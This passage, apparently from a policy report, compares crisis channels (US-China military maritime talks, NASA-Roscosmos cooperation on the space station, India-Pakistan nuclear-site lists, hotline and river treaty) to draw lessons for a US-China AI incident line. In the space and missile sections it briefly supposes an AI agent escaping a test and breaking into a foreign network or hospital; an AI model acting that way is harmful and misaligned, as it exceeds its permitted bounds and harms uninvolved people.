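If safety talks encouraged American operations, stopping the talks should have reduced those operations. The two countries held no maritime meetings between August 2022 and April 2024, but American flights continued. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Pentagon may be biased in counting its rival's misconduct, and the rise began before China cancelled the meetings. Still, the figures don't suggest that the suspension kept American forces farther from China.

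The seat-belt argument is more persuasive about motives. Thomas Schelling assumed that rivals share an interest in avoiding accidents, but a government that wants its opponent to feel unsafe shares that interest only partly. Kan reports a related assessment that China was deliberately trying to push American forces away, so the confrontations came from conflicting interests rather than misunderstandings. Talks can do little to prevent dangerous manoeuvres that a pilot's superiors approve of.

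China could raise the same objection to an AI incident line if it came to believe the line made American companies more willing to test dangerous agents.

### Did suspension win concessions?

China has often suspended military exchanges to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, including after sales announced in October 2008 and January 2010. The second sale suggests that the first suspension had not changed American policy, and the United States has continued to sell weapons to Taiwan since.

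China's 2022 suspension of talks has a more mixed record. In April 2023 Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of travelling to Taiwan. China could call that a success for the suspension, but its military exercises in August 2022 probably mattered more, because they had frightened Taiwan far more than the cancelled meetings had inconvenienced Washington.

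China also failed to get US sanctions lifted on its next defence minister, Li Shangfu. The United States had imposed them in 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and in June 2023 Li refused to meet Austin formally while they remained. Xi removed Li that October for other reasons, and his replacement was not under sanctions, so military talks could resume without either side giving in.

China won its clearest concession, though a small one, by withholding cooperation on drugs, an issue American voters cared about. American officials wanted its help to limit the chemicals used to make fentanyl, which was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. When China agreed at Woodside to resume that work, the United States lifted trade restrictions on a forensic institute belonging to China's police ministry. It had imposed them in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, in western China.

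The military talks gave China less leverage. According to Kan, some Americans argued that US officials had created this leverage themselves by showing how much they wanted the meetings. In 2011 Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said contacts should be neither a reward nor a punishment, partly as an appeal to China to stop suspending them.

China was unlikely to agree because, according to a 1999 study that Kan cites, its military leaders saw contact with the Americans as "a political undertaking for strategic reasons" rather than as professional business between officers. Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, later said that Western armed forces expect openness to produce trust, whereas China thinks trust has to come first. A government that holds this view will naturally close its channels when trust collapses.

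Suspending the talks could be worthwhile for China even if Washington conceded nothing. It let Beijing show its anger to domestic and foreign audiences without using force, and the meetings were easy to restart. This fits the repeated-game prediction that governments are more willing to suspend channels that are easy to restore.

### Military contacts in late 2026

The maritime talks have been regular since they resumed. UA.News reports two meetings a year since April 2024. In 2026 the two militaries met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The Shanghai session began two days after Washington announced its new restrictions on AI chips.

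Regional commanders have also resumed contact. Their contacts lapsed for about two years after the September 2024 call, though neither side is known to have announced a suspension. In 2026, General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the region, in Canada. UA.News dates the meeting to August, while The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) puts it in September.

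Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the Pentagon described the November meeting of the crisis communication working group as annual, which supports the Chinese count of four meetings. A Pentagon director responsible for China, Taiwan and Mongolia met a Chinese senior colonel. Officials at that level can prepare procedures, but someone more senior would have to approve the message in a serious crisis.

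Beijing now seems keener than Washington on a new written agreement. On 26 September it announced that the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about preventing and managing crises. The American summaries of the September summit did not mention the memorandum, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The Korea Times reports that progress was slow by early December because members of the Trump administration disagreed about it. This is unusual, since for most of the past three decades the Americans were the ones asking for better crisis communication.

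Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China. The Pentagon had spent months preparing for separate visits to China by Colby and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. None of the contacts restored since 2023 has faced a crisis like the one that followed Pelosi's visit.

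## The International Space Station after Crimea and the invasion of Ukraine

NASA, the American space agency, and Roscosmos, Russia's state space corporation, kept operating the International Space Station together after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They can't easily separate, because each runs one segment of the station and neither segment can work properly alone. By contrast, when China cancelled military talks in 2022, its ships and aircraft could carry on as before. Much other scientific cooperation with Russia stopped after the invasion of Ukraine, so the station is a useful test of whether rivals keep working together when they physically depend on each other.

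### How the two segments depend on each other

The station orbits about 250 miles up, where traces of air slow it down, so it gradually sinks unless a spacecraft's engines push it back up. After the United States retired its space shuttles in 2011, Russian engines did almost all of this work. NASA's *The International Space Station*, last updated in July 2024, describes other ways the American and Russian segments depend on each other. American gyroscopes control which way the station points from day to day, but Russian thrusters take over when a spacecraft docks or the gyroscopes reach their limits. American solar arrays send extra power to the Russian segment, and NASA's satellites provide most of the station's contact with the ground.

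The crews depend on each other too. Neither NASA nor Roscosmos trains its crew to run the other's segment without help, so at least one American and one Russian must always be aboard. The agencies also couldn't easily split the station in two, because it wasn't designed to be taken apart.

### The exemption of April 2014

On 2 April 2014 NASA told its centres in a memo to suspend contact with Russian government representatives because of Russia's actions in Ukraine. The ban covered travel, visits, meetings, emails and video calls. The memo, printed in *NASA Restricts Contacts with Russia Except for ISS* (2014), exempted only the operation of the International Space Station. The US Energy Department made a similar exception for its nuclear security work that month.

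In 2014, NASA announced that it was suspending "the majority of its ongoing engagements" with Russia but exempted the space station, which accounted for most of its dealings with the country, according to CBS News' *Space station exempt from ban on NASA-Russia contact* (2014). The exemption also preserved the Americans' only way of getting to the station, since they had no crew spacecraft of their own. If NASA had cut off access, "it would be the end" of the station, the space policy scholar John Logsdon said in Associated Press' *NASA cuts ties with Russia except on space station* (2014). NASA used its announcement to press Congress to pay for American crew spacecraft so that it could stop buying seats from Russia.

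The status of other joint work was less certain. In *How Does NASA's Ban on Russian Contact Affect Curiosity?*, Dreier (2014) pointed out that Russian scientists had supplied an instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars and still led the work on it. The instrument kept working, but the scientists had no explicit exemption from the ban, as the station did.

In May 2014 Dmitry Rogozin, then a Russian deputy prime minister, said Russia would not keep the station going beyond 2020, although Washington wanted it to. By February 2015 Roscosmos had decided to stay until 2024.

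### Threats and a seat exchange in 2022

Four days after the invasion of Ukraine began, Kathy Lueders, who ran NASA's station operations, said it would be "very difficult for us to be operating on our own", according to AFP's *NASA exploring ways to keep ISS afloat without Russian help* (2022). Rogozin, who by then ran Roscosmos, said in late April that Russia had already decided to leave the station and would give its partners a year's notice. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Russia had also responded to sanctions by stopping Soyuz launches from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana.

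NASA and Roscosmos nevertheless signed an agreement on 14 July to carry each other's crews, according to Interfax's *Russia, U.S. sign ISS cross-flights agreement* (2022). Americans would fly on Soyuz and Russians on the American company SpaceX's Crew Dragon, and neither agency would pay the other. NASA said mixed crews would ensure that someone trained to look after each segment of the station remained aboard if a fault or medical emergency forced one spacecraft and its crew to return early (*NASA Statement On Integrated Crew Flights*, reprinted by Cowing, 2022).

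President Vladimir Putin replaced Rogozin the next day. On 26 July the new head of Roscosmos, Yuri Borisov, announced that Russia would leave "after 2024", without setting a departure date. The Russian segment's flight director, Vladimir Solovyov, then said in an interview published by Roscosmos that Russia had to stay until its own planned station was operating, probably in 2028. He warned that if Russia stopped crewed flights for several years, "it will be very difficult to restore what has been achieved", according to BusinessWorld.

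Frank Rubio of NASA flew on a Soyuz in September 2022, and the cosmonaut Anna Kikina flew on a Crew Dragon in October. Two months later Rubio's Soyuz leaked coolant while docked, so its crew of three could not count on it to bring them home. NASA and SpaceX concluded that the docked Crew Dragon could take one extra person in an emergency, at greater risk of injury, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). The other two would have had no way to evacuate. Roscosmos sent up a replacement Soyuz, and the three returned in September 2023 after more than a year in space. The auditors, who were often critical of the programme, found that the agencies had coordinated well.

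### Less dependence, but a longer commitment

American spacecraft can now do some of the work that only Russian engines used to do. The American cargo ship Cygnus can give the station a small push, though as of 2024 it needed the Russian segment to hold the station steady. A cargo version of Dragon first tested a boost in November 2024. The following August, SpaceX launched a Dragon with two extra engines and separate fuel tanks in its rear section. A NASA manager said this equipment had about 1.5 times the boosting capability of Russia's Progress cargo ship, according to Spaceflight Now's *Launch preview* (2025). That is about a quarter to a third of the boosting the station needs in a year, according to *SpaceX’s latest Dragon mission will breathe more fire at the space station*.

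Dragon's new ability to raise the station's orbit soon mattered. In late November 2025, part of the launch pad at Baikonur in Kazakhstan collapsed during a Soyuz launch. Russia's other pads were unsuitable, so it temporarily could not send crews or cargo to the station, according to NASASpaceflight (2025). It had to postpone a Progress flight due on 21 December. On 29 December, Dragon fired its engines for more than 19 minutes and raised the orbit by nearly two miles, its fifth boost since September, according to NASA (2025). Roscosmos repaired the pad in time to schedule a cargo launch for 22 March 2026.

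Dragon has made the Americans less dependent on Russian engines, but they still need Russia to bring the station down safely. The inspector general described a plan for two Progress ships to work with a new American spacecraft to guide the station into the Pacific in 2031. As of 2024, Russia had committed to the station only until 2028, so the inspector general could not say whether a controlled descent would be possible.

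In July 2026, Russia extended its commitment to the station until 2030, when NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, met Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, at Baikonur. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports that NASA confirmed Bakanov's account of the agreement. Europe, Japan and Canada had already committed to the same date. The seat exchange was also extended until 2030. Kommersant's *«Роскосмос» и NASA в четвертый раз продлили перекрестные полеты на МКС* reports that this was the exchange's fourth extension and that Bakanov said the Americans had asked for it. A later Kommersant article reported that a Russian deputy prime minister said in October that the partners were discussing operations until 2032.

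American sanctions have left the station as the only joint project between NASA and Roscosmos, according to *Isaakman plans to meet with the head of Roscosmos* (2026). Cooperation has shrunk to a project that neither side can easily leave, rather than spreading to other subjects as functionalists hoped practical cooperation would.

The agencies also disagree about a leak. Since 2019, air has been escaping from a tunnel between the Russian segment and a docking port for cargo ships. NASA told Congress in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped, but they returned. On 5 June, NASA ordered five of the seven people aboard to shelter in Crew Dragon while two cosmonauts prepared a major repair, according to *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter* (2026). The five included a cosmonaut who had arrived on the American spacecraft and an American who had arrived on a Soyuz. Roscosmos then postponed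 the repair and used sealant again. According to *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next*, the head of NASA's safety panel called the leaks "one of the most significant safety risks of the program".

Physical dependence has kept NASA and Roscosmos talking about the leaks, but they still disagree about how serious the leaks are. Both agencies have studied the same tunnel for years and have people living near it. They did agree to close a hatch between the two segments whenever anyone opens the tunnel, a precaution they could take without resolving that disagreement.

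### Cooperation that was easier to leave

Other scientific partners of Russia responded to the 2022 invasion differently.

| Joint work | What happened |
|---|---|
| Europe's Rosalind Franklin Mars rover | The European Space Agency (ESA) suspended the launch in March 2022 and ended the partnership in July |
| eROSITA, a German X-ray telescope on a Russian satellite | Its German operators put it on standby in February 2022 |
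| Arctic Council, a forum of eight Arctic states | The other seven members paused their participation in March 2022; working groups that include Russia resumed online meetings in 2024 |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | It ended cooperation with Russia on 30 November 2024 but kept its agreement with an international institute in the Russian town of Dubna |

The Mars rover complicates the argument from dependence, because ESA ended the partnership even though it relied on Russia for the rocket, the landing platform and the heaters that would keep the rover warm. The rover was almost ready for launch that September. Ending the partnership delayed the landing by years and meant ESA had to turn to NASA for help, but the rover could be stored safely in the meantime. ESA and Roscosmos kept operating a joint spacecraft already orbiting Mars with Russian instruments aboard. Dependence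 seems to protect cooperation much more when a break would wreck something already running than when it would only delay a future project.

The Arctic Council could do part of its work without Russia. In June 2022, its other members resumed projects that did not involve Russia, but Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline, so studies of wildlife and thawing ground had large gaps. Specialists returned to joint work before ministers did, as functionalists would expect, but they took two years to resume meetings and then met only online.

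CERN ended its cooperation with Russia slowly. Its council barred new projects in March 2022 but let existing agreements run until they expired. Several hundred researchers at Russian institutes had been working on CERN's experiments, and the delay gave it more than two years to reassign their work. Russia hosts the Dubna institute and provides most of its budget, but CERN kept working with it because it is an international organisation with several member states, a distinction Ukraine objected to.

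### The law that kept NASA and China apart

The United States and China never developed the dependence that ties NASA to Roscosmos. In 2009 Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to start discussing human spaceflight, and NASA's administrator visited China the following year. But in April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China, or on hosting official Chinese visitors, unless a law specifically allowed it. The provision is usually called the Wolf Amendment, after Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who wrote it. He objected to China's human rights record and feared that China would acquire American technology.

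Later versions of the restriction let NASA proceed with an activity if it first consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the activity will not pass on sensitive technology. Congress has kept renewing the restriction in annual spending laws. It also covers Michael Kratsios's White House office, so it could complicate his part in the AI talks.

China finished building its own space station in 2022. The law probably did not cause the separation by itself, since the United States already distrusted China's space programme and China had never been a partner in the international station. But the law stopped the two agencies from exploring whether they could work together. If relations improve now, the agencies will have no shared hardware or mixed crews to build on.

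NASA and China's space agency have still exchanged a little safety information. In 2021 they shared data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars to avoid a collision. In October 2025 a NASA official said the Chinese agency had warned NASA for the first time that two satellites might collide, and had offered to move its own. A law that prevents joint programmes can still allow brief warnings that also protect the sender.

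### Is dependence the best explanation?

The partners seem to have kept cooperating on the station more for what they could still get from it than for what they had already spent. Sunk cost may have played some part, since NASA alone had invested about $118 billion in the station by 2022, according to its inspector general, and politicians would not want to explain why that money was wasted. But past spending did not save the partnerships on the Mars rover or the German telescope, even though ESA had spent years and a great deal of money on the rover and the German scientists had already launched their telescope.

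Crew safety, the reason NASA gave, better explains the seat exchange. It can't explain the whole partnership, because the agencies could have brought everyone home and shut the station down. That would still have required some cooperation to control the descent of the 420-tonne station, which could otherwise come down over a populated area. But safety didn't require the agencies to extend the programme to 2030.

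The 1998 agreement between the partner governments lets a country leave the space station by giving a year's notice, a rule Rogozin promised to follow. CERN also followed legal procedures quite closely in its decisions. In both cases the law slowed any exit, which gave people time to reconsider or make other arrangements, but it did not require them to stay permanently.

Both agencies also had strong reasons to continue. Russia has nowhere else to send its cosmonauts until its own station is ready, and NASA wants to avoid a gap between the ISS and the private stations that replace it. Ernst Haas would have expected organisations with so much to lose to defend the partnership at home. Solovyov did so publicly the day after his new boss announced that Russia would leave.

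The Americans came to depend less on Russia as they gained their own crew spacecraft in 2020 and began regular station boosts in 2025. If physical dependence alone explained the cooperation, it should have weakened, but Russia extended its commitment. This is only weak evidence against dependence, because Dragon has replaced only part of what Russia provides, and neither side wants to pay for a full replacement on a station with a few years left. Dependence best explains why neither government could suspend the work for a few months in protest, as China did with its military talks, while the agencies' wish to keep flying people better explains why they extended it.

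Dependence also let Russia make threats. Rogozin could make headlines by talking about withdrawal because the Americans were widely known to need Russian engines. The threat was weak because carrying it out would have ended Russia's own human spaceflight programme. It would have been much more credible if Russia had not also needed the United States.

### Is there anything similar in AI?

The United States and China depend on each other for some of the materials and technology behind AI, but their dependence differs from that of the space station's partners. American manufacturers need Chinese minerals and Chinese developers want American chips. Each government uses the other's dependence as leverage while trying to end its own. Either side can cut supplies gradually, and neither would immediately lose control of a system it was running.

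American developers have closer ties to each other. Anthropic runs its models partly on Google's chips, although the two companies sell competing models. They therefore have a strong reason to stay in contact about prices and computing capacity, but much less reason to tell each other about a dangerous test result.

Governments could try to create dependence deliberately, for example by building a monitoring system that works only while both countries operate it. The station's partners accepted similar dependence in the 1990s, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good. Washington and Beijing would find this much harder now, since each would fear the other might switch the system off during a crisis. Software is also easier to replace than a section of a space station, so the dependence might not last.

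Satellite traffic is a closer comparison. In July 2026 Bakanov said NASA had asked to coordinate the two countries' satellites more closely to avoid collisions. Each agency needs to know where the other's satellites are going, even though it doesn't depend on them. AI agents from rival countries also share an environment, the internet, and their operators could benefit from similar warnings. But the shared interest is weaker there, because debris from a collision can hit anyone's satellites, including those of the country that caused it, while an AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital may do no harm to the country it came from.

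## India and Pakistan: channels that outlasted wars and one that did not

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars since 1947. Every New Year's Day since 1992, each has told the other where its nuclear sites are. Their armies also have a telephone line, which they used to agree a ceasefire in May 2025. But in April 2025 India suspended a river-sharing treaty that had lasted through wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. All three arrangements went through the same crisis, which makes it easier to compare what each government was willing to give up.

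### The lists of nuclear sites

In June 1981 Israeli jets bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan began to fear that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plants. Two years later Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to such an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai, according to *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024). In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed an agreement to that effect on 31 December 1988.

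The agreement covers reactors, plants that enrich uranium or make nuclear fuel, and stores with significant amounts of radioactive material. Neither country may damage the other's sites or help anyone else do so. Each must give the other the latitude and longitude of its own sites every 1 January and whenever they change, according to the text in NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. Diplomats exchange the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi.

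Only the lists from 1999 are public. They give positions in degrees and minutes, without seconds, so they are accurate to about two kilometres at best. The listed point also does not have to be the site itself, and Mehmood calculates that the site could be up to six kilometres away, within an area of about 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave only the coordinates of a nearby town.

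Neither side has a right to check the other's list. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contact about the agreement, but India refused, partly because it feared that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections. *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement* (Dalton, 2017) reports that Indian and Pakistani analysts consistently say the lists are incomplete, and that some think each country leaves out an enrichment plant. Mehmood argues that an incomplete list would not break the agreement, because the text does not say a list must include every site. That is a generous reading, since the text defines nuclear sites broadly and makes no exception for secret ones.

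### Thirty-five exchanges

India's foreign ministry counted the 1 January 2026 exchange of nuclear installation lists with Pakistan as the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

| Shock | Next exchange | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil war, May to July 1999 | 1 January 2000 | About five months |
| Attack on India's parliament, 13 December 2001 | 1 January 2002 | 19 days |
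| Attacks in Mumbai, 26 to 29 November 2008 | 1 January 2009 | About five weeks |
| Air strikes around Balakot, February 2019 | 1 January 2020 | About ten months |
| Fighting of 7 to 10 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Almost eight months |

The two governments use the channel on only one day a year, so this record is less impressive than it looks. Four days of fighting in May, for example, could not interrupt an exchange in January. The hardest test came in the winter of 2001 to 2002, when India blamed Pakistan-based militants for the attack on its parliament and both countries moved huge numbers of troops to the border. They exchanged the lists while those armies faced each other. The exchange of January 2009 was also a real test. It went ahead even though a broad security dialogue, held with interruptions since 1988, had stopped in 2008.

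Wars are a better test of the promise not to attack, and Mehmood finds no verified case of either country striking the other's nuclear sites. In May 2025 a rumour spread that India had hit a nuclear storage facility in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. Both governments denied that India had struck such a facility, according to Chatham House's *India–Pakistan ceasefire remains shaky, with relations unlikely to return to status quo*, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani facility had leaked radiation.

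India bombed Pakistani military bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether any of these bases were on Pakistan's list. Dalton thinks they were not. He says both countries almost certainly leave their weapons storage sites off their lists and would probably target such sites in an escalating war. If he is right, the agreement protects reactors and fuel plants but not the nuclear weapons sites that a general would most want to destroy.

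NTI's *Risky Business* credits the agreement with keeping nuclear facilities safe in 2025. The agreement may have helped, but India had other good reasons not to attack Pakistan's facilities. Fallout could have drifted across the border, and Pakistan could have attacked Indian reactors in return.

### Is the exchange only a ritual?

Dalton calls the agreement "merely symbolic". In 1988, when both nuclear programmes were small and secret, it addressed Pakistan's real fear of a surprise attack. Both countries now have well over a hundred warheads, which deter an attack more than the agreement does. Other critics add that satellites can find most large nuclear sites anyway.

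Mehmood replies that the two armies presumably enter the coordinates into their weapons systems as places to avoid. He offers no direct evidence, and the claim is hard to reconcile with how vague the coordinates are. An artillery officer told to avoid 113 square kilometres would have to spare many ordinary targets. Mehmood argues more persuasively that when the two governments have stopped talking, the exchange lets each tell the other, and its own public, that the conflict still has limits.

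*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) attributes the agreement's long life to its narrow scope. The agreement barely affects either country's military plans. In 1994 and again in 1998, India proposed that the two countries also promise not to attack cities and economic centres. Pakistan, whose army is weaker than India's, refused because it relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation against such targets to deter an invasion.

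### The generals' hotline

The Indian and Pakistani armies each have a director-general of military operations (DGMO), who runs operations from headquarters. Akhtar and Neog date the hotline between the two DGMOs to 1965, while Mehmood reports that the governments agreed to re-establish it in 1990, so it probably fell out of use in between. In February 2021 the two DGMOs issued a joint statement recommitting their armies to a ceasefire in Kashmir, and firing across the dividing line fell sharply, according to the news site Nukta.

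On 22 April 2025, militants killed 26 civilians, most of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and fired missiles at nine sites there on 7 May. India's director general of military operations (DGMO), Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart after the strikes to explain them, but that Pakistan had brusquely turned him down. So the hotline between the two DGMOs was of little use at the start of the fighting, when Pakistan was preparing to retaliate.

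Three days later, Pakistan's DGMO, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called Ghai. BasisPoint Insight's *India Agrees To Ceasefire, Military Asserts Pakistan Air Defence Rendered Untenable* (2025) reports that India's foreign secretary confirmed the ceasefire after this call. The two sides agreed to stop all firing at 5 pm Indian time, according to Michigan Public (2025). Each accused the other of violations that night, and on 11 May India said in a hotline message that it would respond if violations continued.

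The ceasefire held after the generals' next call, which they had arranged for noon on 12 May. According to The Week's *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025), the call started about five hours late because Pakistan wanted to discuss matters beyond the generals' military mandate. Business Recorder's *Talks between military operation chiefs of Pakistan, India focus on ceasefire* (2025), citing Pakistani sources, gave a warmer account of what was apparently the same call, describing its tone as "defensive and cooperative".

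The hotline was only one reason for the ceasefire. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) concludes that the United States played a major role, especially in the final hours, and President Trump announced the agreement before either government confirmed it. American diplomats could probably have relayed a time to stop firing, but the hotline would have been harder to replace over the next two days, when both armies were reporting violations and someone had to decide whether the ceasefire had failed.

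Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) argues that having no way to resolve their differences encouraged both countries to escalate, and recommends a discreet channel between senior political figures. Two generals can agree on a ceasefire, but they have no authority to discuss India's allegation that Pakistan supports militants.

### The missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. On 11 March India admitted that it had fired the missile by accident, blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, and said it regretted the incident. Pakistan's foreign ministry demanded to know why India had not told it immediately. The DGMO hotline was working, but Indian officers reportedly did not use it to explain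 what had happened.

The missile spent less than four minutes over Pakistan, so a call could hardly have reached the right officer before it landed. But a call soon afterwards would still have helped, because Pakistani commanders had to decide whether this was an attack and whether more missiles were coming.

Two earlier agreements came close to covering the accident. In 2005 India and Pakistan promised to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, and in 2007 they signed an agreement on accidents involving nuclear weapons. But this was a cruise missile launched by accident, without a nuclear warhead, so Indian officials could tell themselves that no agreement clearly required them to call Pakistan.

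Indian officials could still have called without a formal duty to do so. They may have spent the two days trying to find out what had happened, or they may have wanted to avoid admitting an embarrassing mistake. India dismissed three air force officers that August for failing to follow procedures. Public evidence does not establish which reason mattered more.

Of these cases, this is the closest parallel to an AI agent that escapes a test and breaks into a foreign network. The country responsible learns first that the event was an accident, and its rival has to guess. India waited two days to explain even though Pakistan might have retaliated, so self-interest does not guarantee that a country will explain quickly. An incident line between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same way if staff must finish an investigation or get a minister's approval before making the first call.

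Pakistan did not retaliate, and the countries exchanged their nuclear lists as usual the following January, as Aaj English TV reported. The timing was also lucky, because Pakistani commanders would have had much less reason to think the missile was a mistake if it had landed during the fighting of May 2025.

### The river treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank brokered in 1960, gave India the use of three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, and gave Pakistan three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. The western rivers all flow through Indian-administered territory before they reach Pakistan, and India may build hydroelectric plants on them within limits. The treaty also created a channel between two commissioners, one appointed by each country, who are supposed to meet every year and exchange data on the rivers.

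On 23 April 2025, the day after the Pahalgam attack, India announced it was holding the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism". In a formal letter to Pakistan, India also cited its population growth, its need for clean energy and Pakistan's refusal to renegotiate the treaty. Pakistan denied supporting the militants and said it would consider any attempt to stop or divert its water "an Act of War". It also reserved the right to suspend the Simla Agreement of 1972, in which the two countries had promised to settle disputes peacefully. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* treats the Simla Agreement as suspended, but in the statement Crisis Group quotes, Pakistan only threatened to suspend it.

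A court of arbitration in The Hague was already hearing a case that Pakistan had filed over Indian hydroelectric plants. In June 2025 it ruled that India's announcement did not end the court's authority over the case, and that the treaty does not let one party suspend it alone. In August it ruled that India must generally let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's unrestricted use. India rejected both rulings because it has never accepted that the court was properly constituted, and the court has no means of forcing it to comply.

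India is not known to have restored the treaty in 2026, and it has continued to plan new hydroelectric projects on the Chenab. India described the suspension as conditional on Pakistan ending its support for militants, but nobody has defined how Pakistan could prove that it had done so, and the suspension may therefore turn out to be permanent. Amit Shah, India's home minister, said in June 2025 that India would never restore the treaty.

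India continued to give some warnings without the treaty. When heavy rain threatened floods in August 2025, it alerted Pakistan through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the river commissioners, and said it was doing so on humanitarian grounds. These warnings were voluntary, and India could stop them at any time.

### Why India suspended the treaty and kept the lists

India suspended the treaty, as linkage would predict. Pakistan valued it more than the other two arrangements, because most of Pakistan's irrigated farmland depends on the Indus and its tributaries. India gave up much less by suspending it, because India is upstream and the treaty restricted what it could build. The nuclear lists and the hotline are worth roughly the same to both countries, so ending them would have hurt India about as much as Pakistan. China had similarly suspended work with the United States on drugs and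 deportations in 2022, when the United States wanted that cooperation more than China did.

India therefore made this choice because Pakistan needed the treaty much more than India did, not just because the treaty was valuable to Pakistan. Pakistan's response fits the same pattern. It closed its airspace to Indian airlines, which had many more flights to reroute than Pakistan's own airlines did.

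But India had wanted to change the treaty before the attack. It formally asked Pakistan to renegotiate in January 2023 and again in 2024, and the river commissioners had not met since May 2022. India's letter gave reasons about population and energy that had nothing to do with terrorism. On this reading, the attack gave India an occasion to leave a treaty it already disliked, and the channel was close to lapsing before India suspended it. This explains why India has shown little interest in restoring the treaty, but not why it acted within a day of the attack or made restoration conditional on Pakistan ending its support for militants.

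India may also have had few milder punishments left by 2025. It had scaled back diplomatic ties after attacks in 2016 and 2019, and the two countries had stopped most of their trade in 2019. After the 2016 attack, India had only paused the river commissioners' meetings, which resumed the following year. In 2025 it also closed the last open land crossing and reduced diplomatic contact further. The shortage of milder options explains the timing better than linkage does, since Pakistan had valued the treaty just as much in 2016.

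Timing may have helped the exchange of nuclear lists survive. In April 2025 the next exchange was more than eight months away, so India's refusal would have been a weak threat, and few angry voters would have noticed it. That explanation no longer applied on 1 January 2026, when the exchange was due. The river treaty was still in abeyance, and either government could have withheld its list. Officials in both capitals handed over the lists that day as usual, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).
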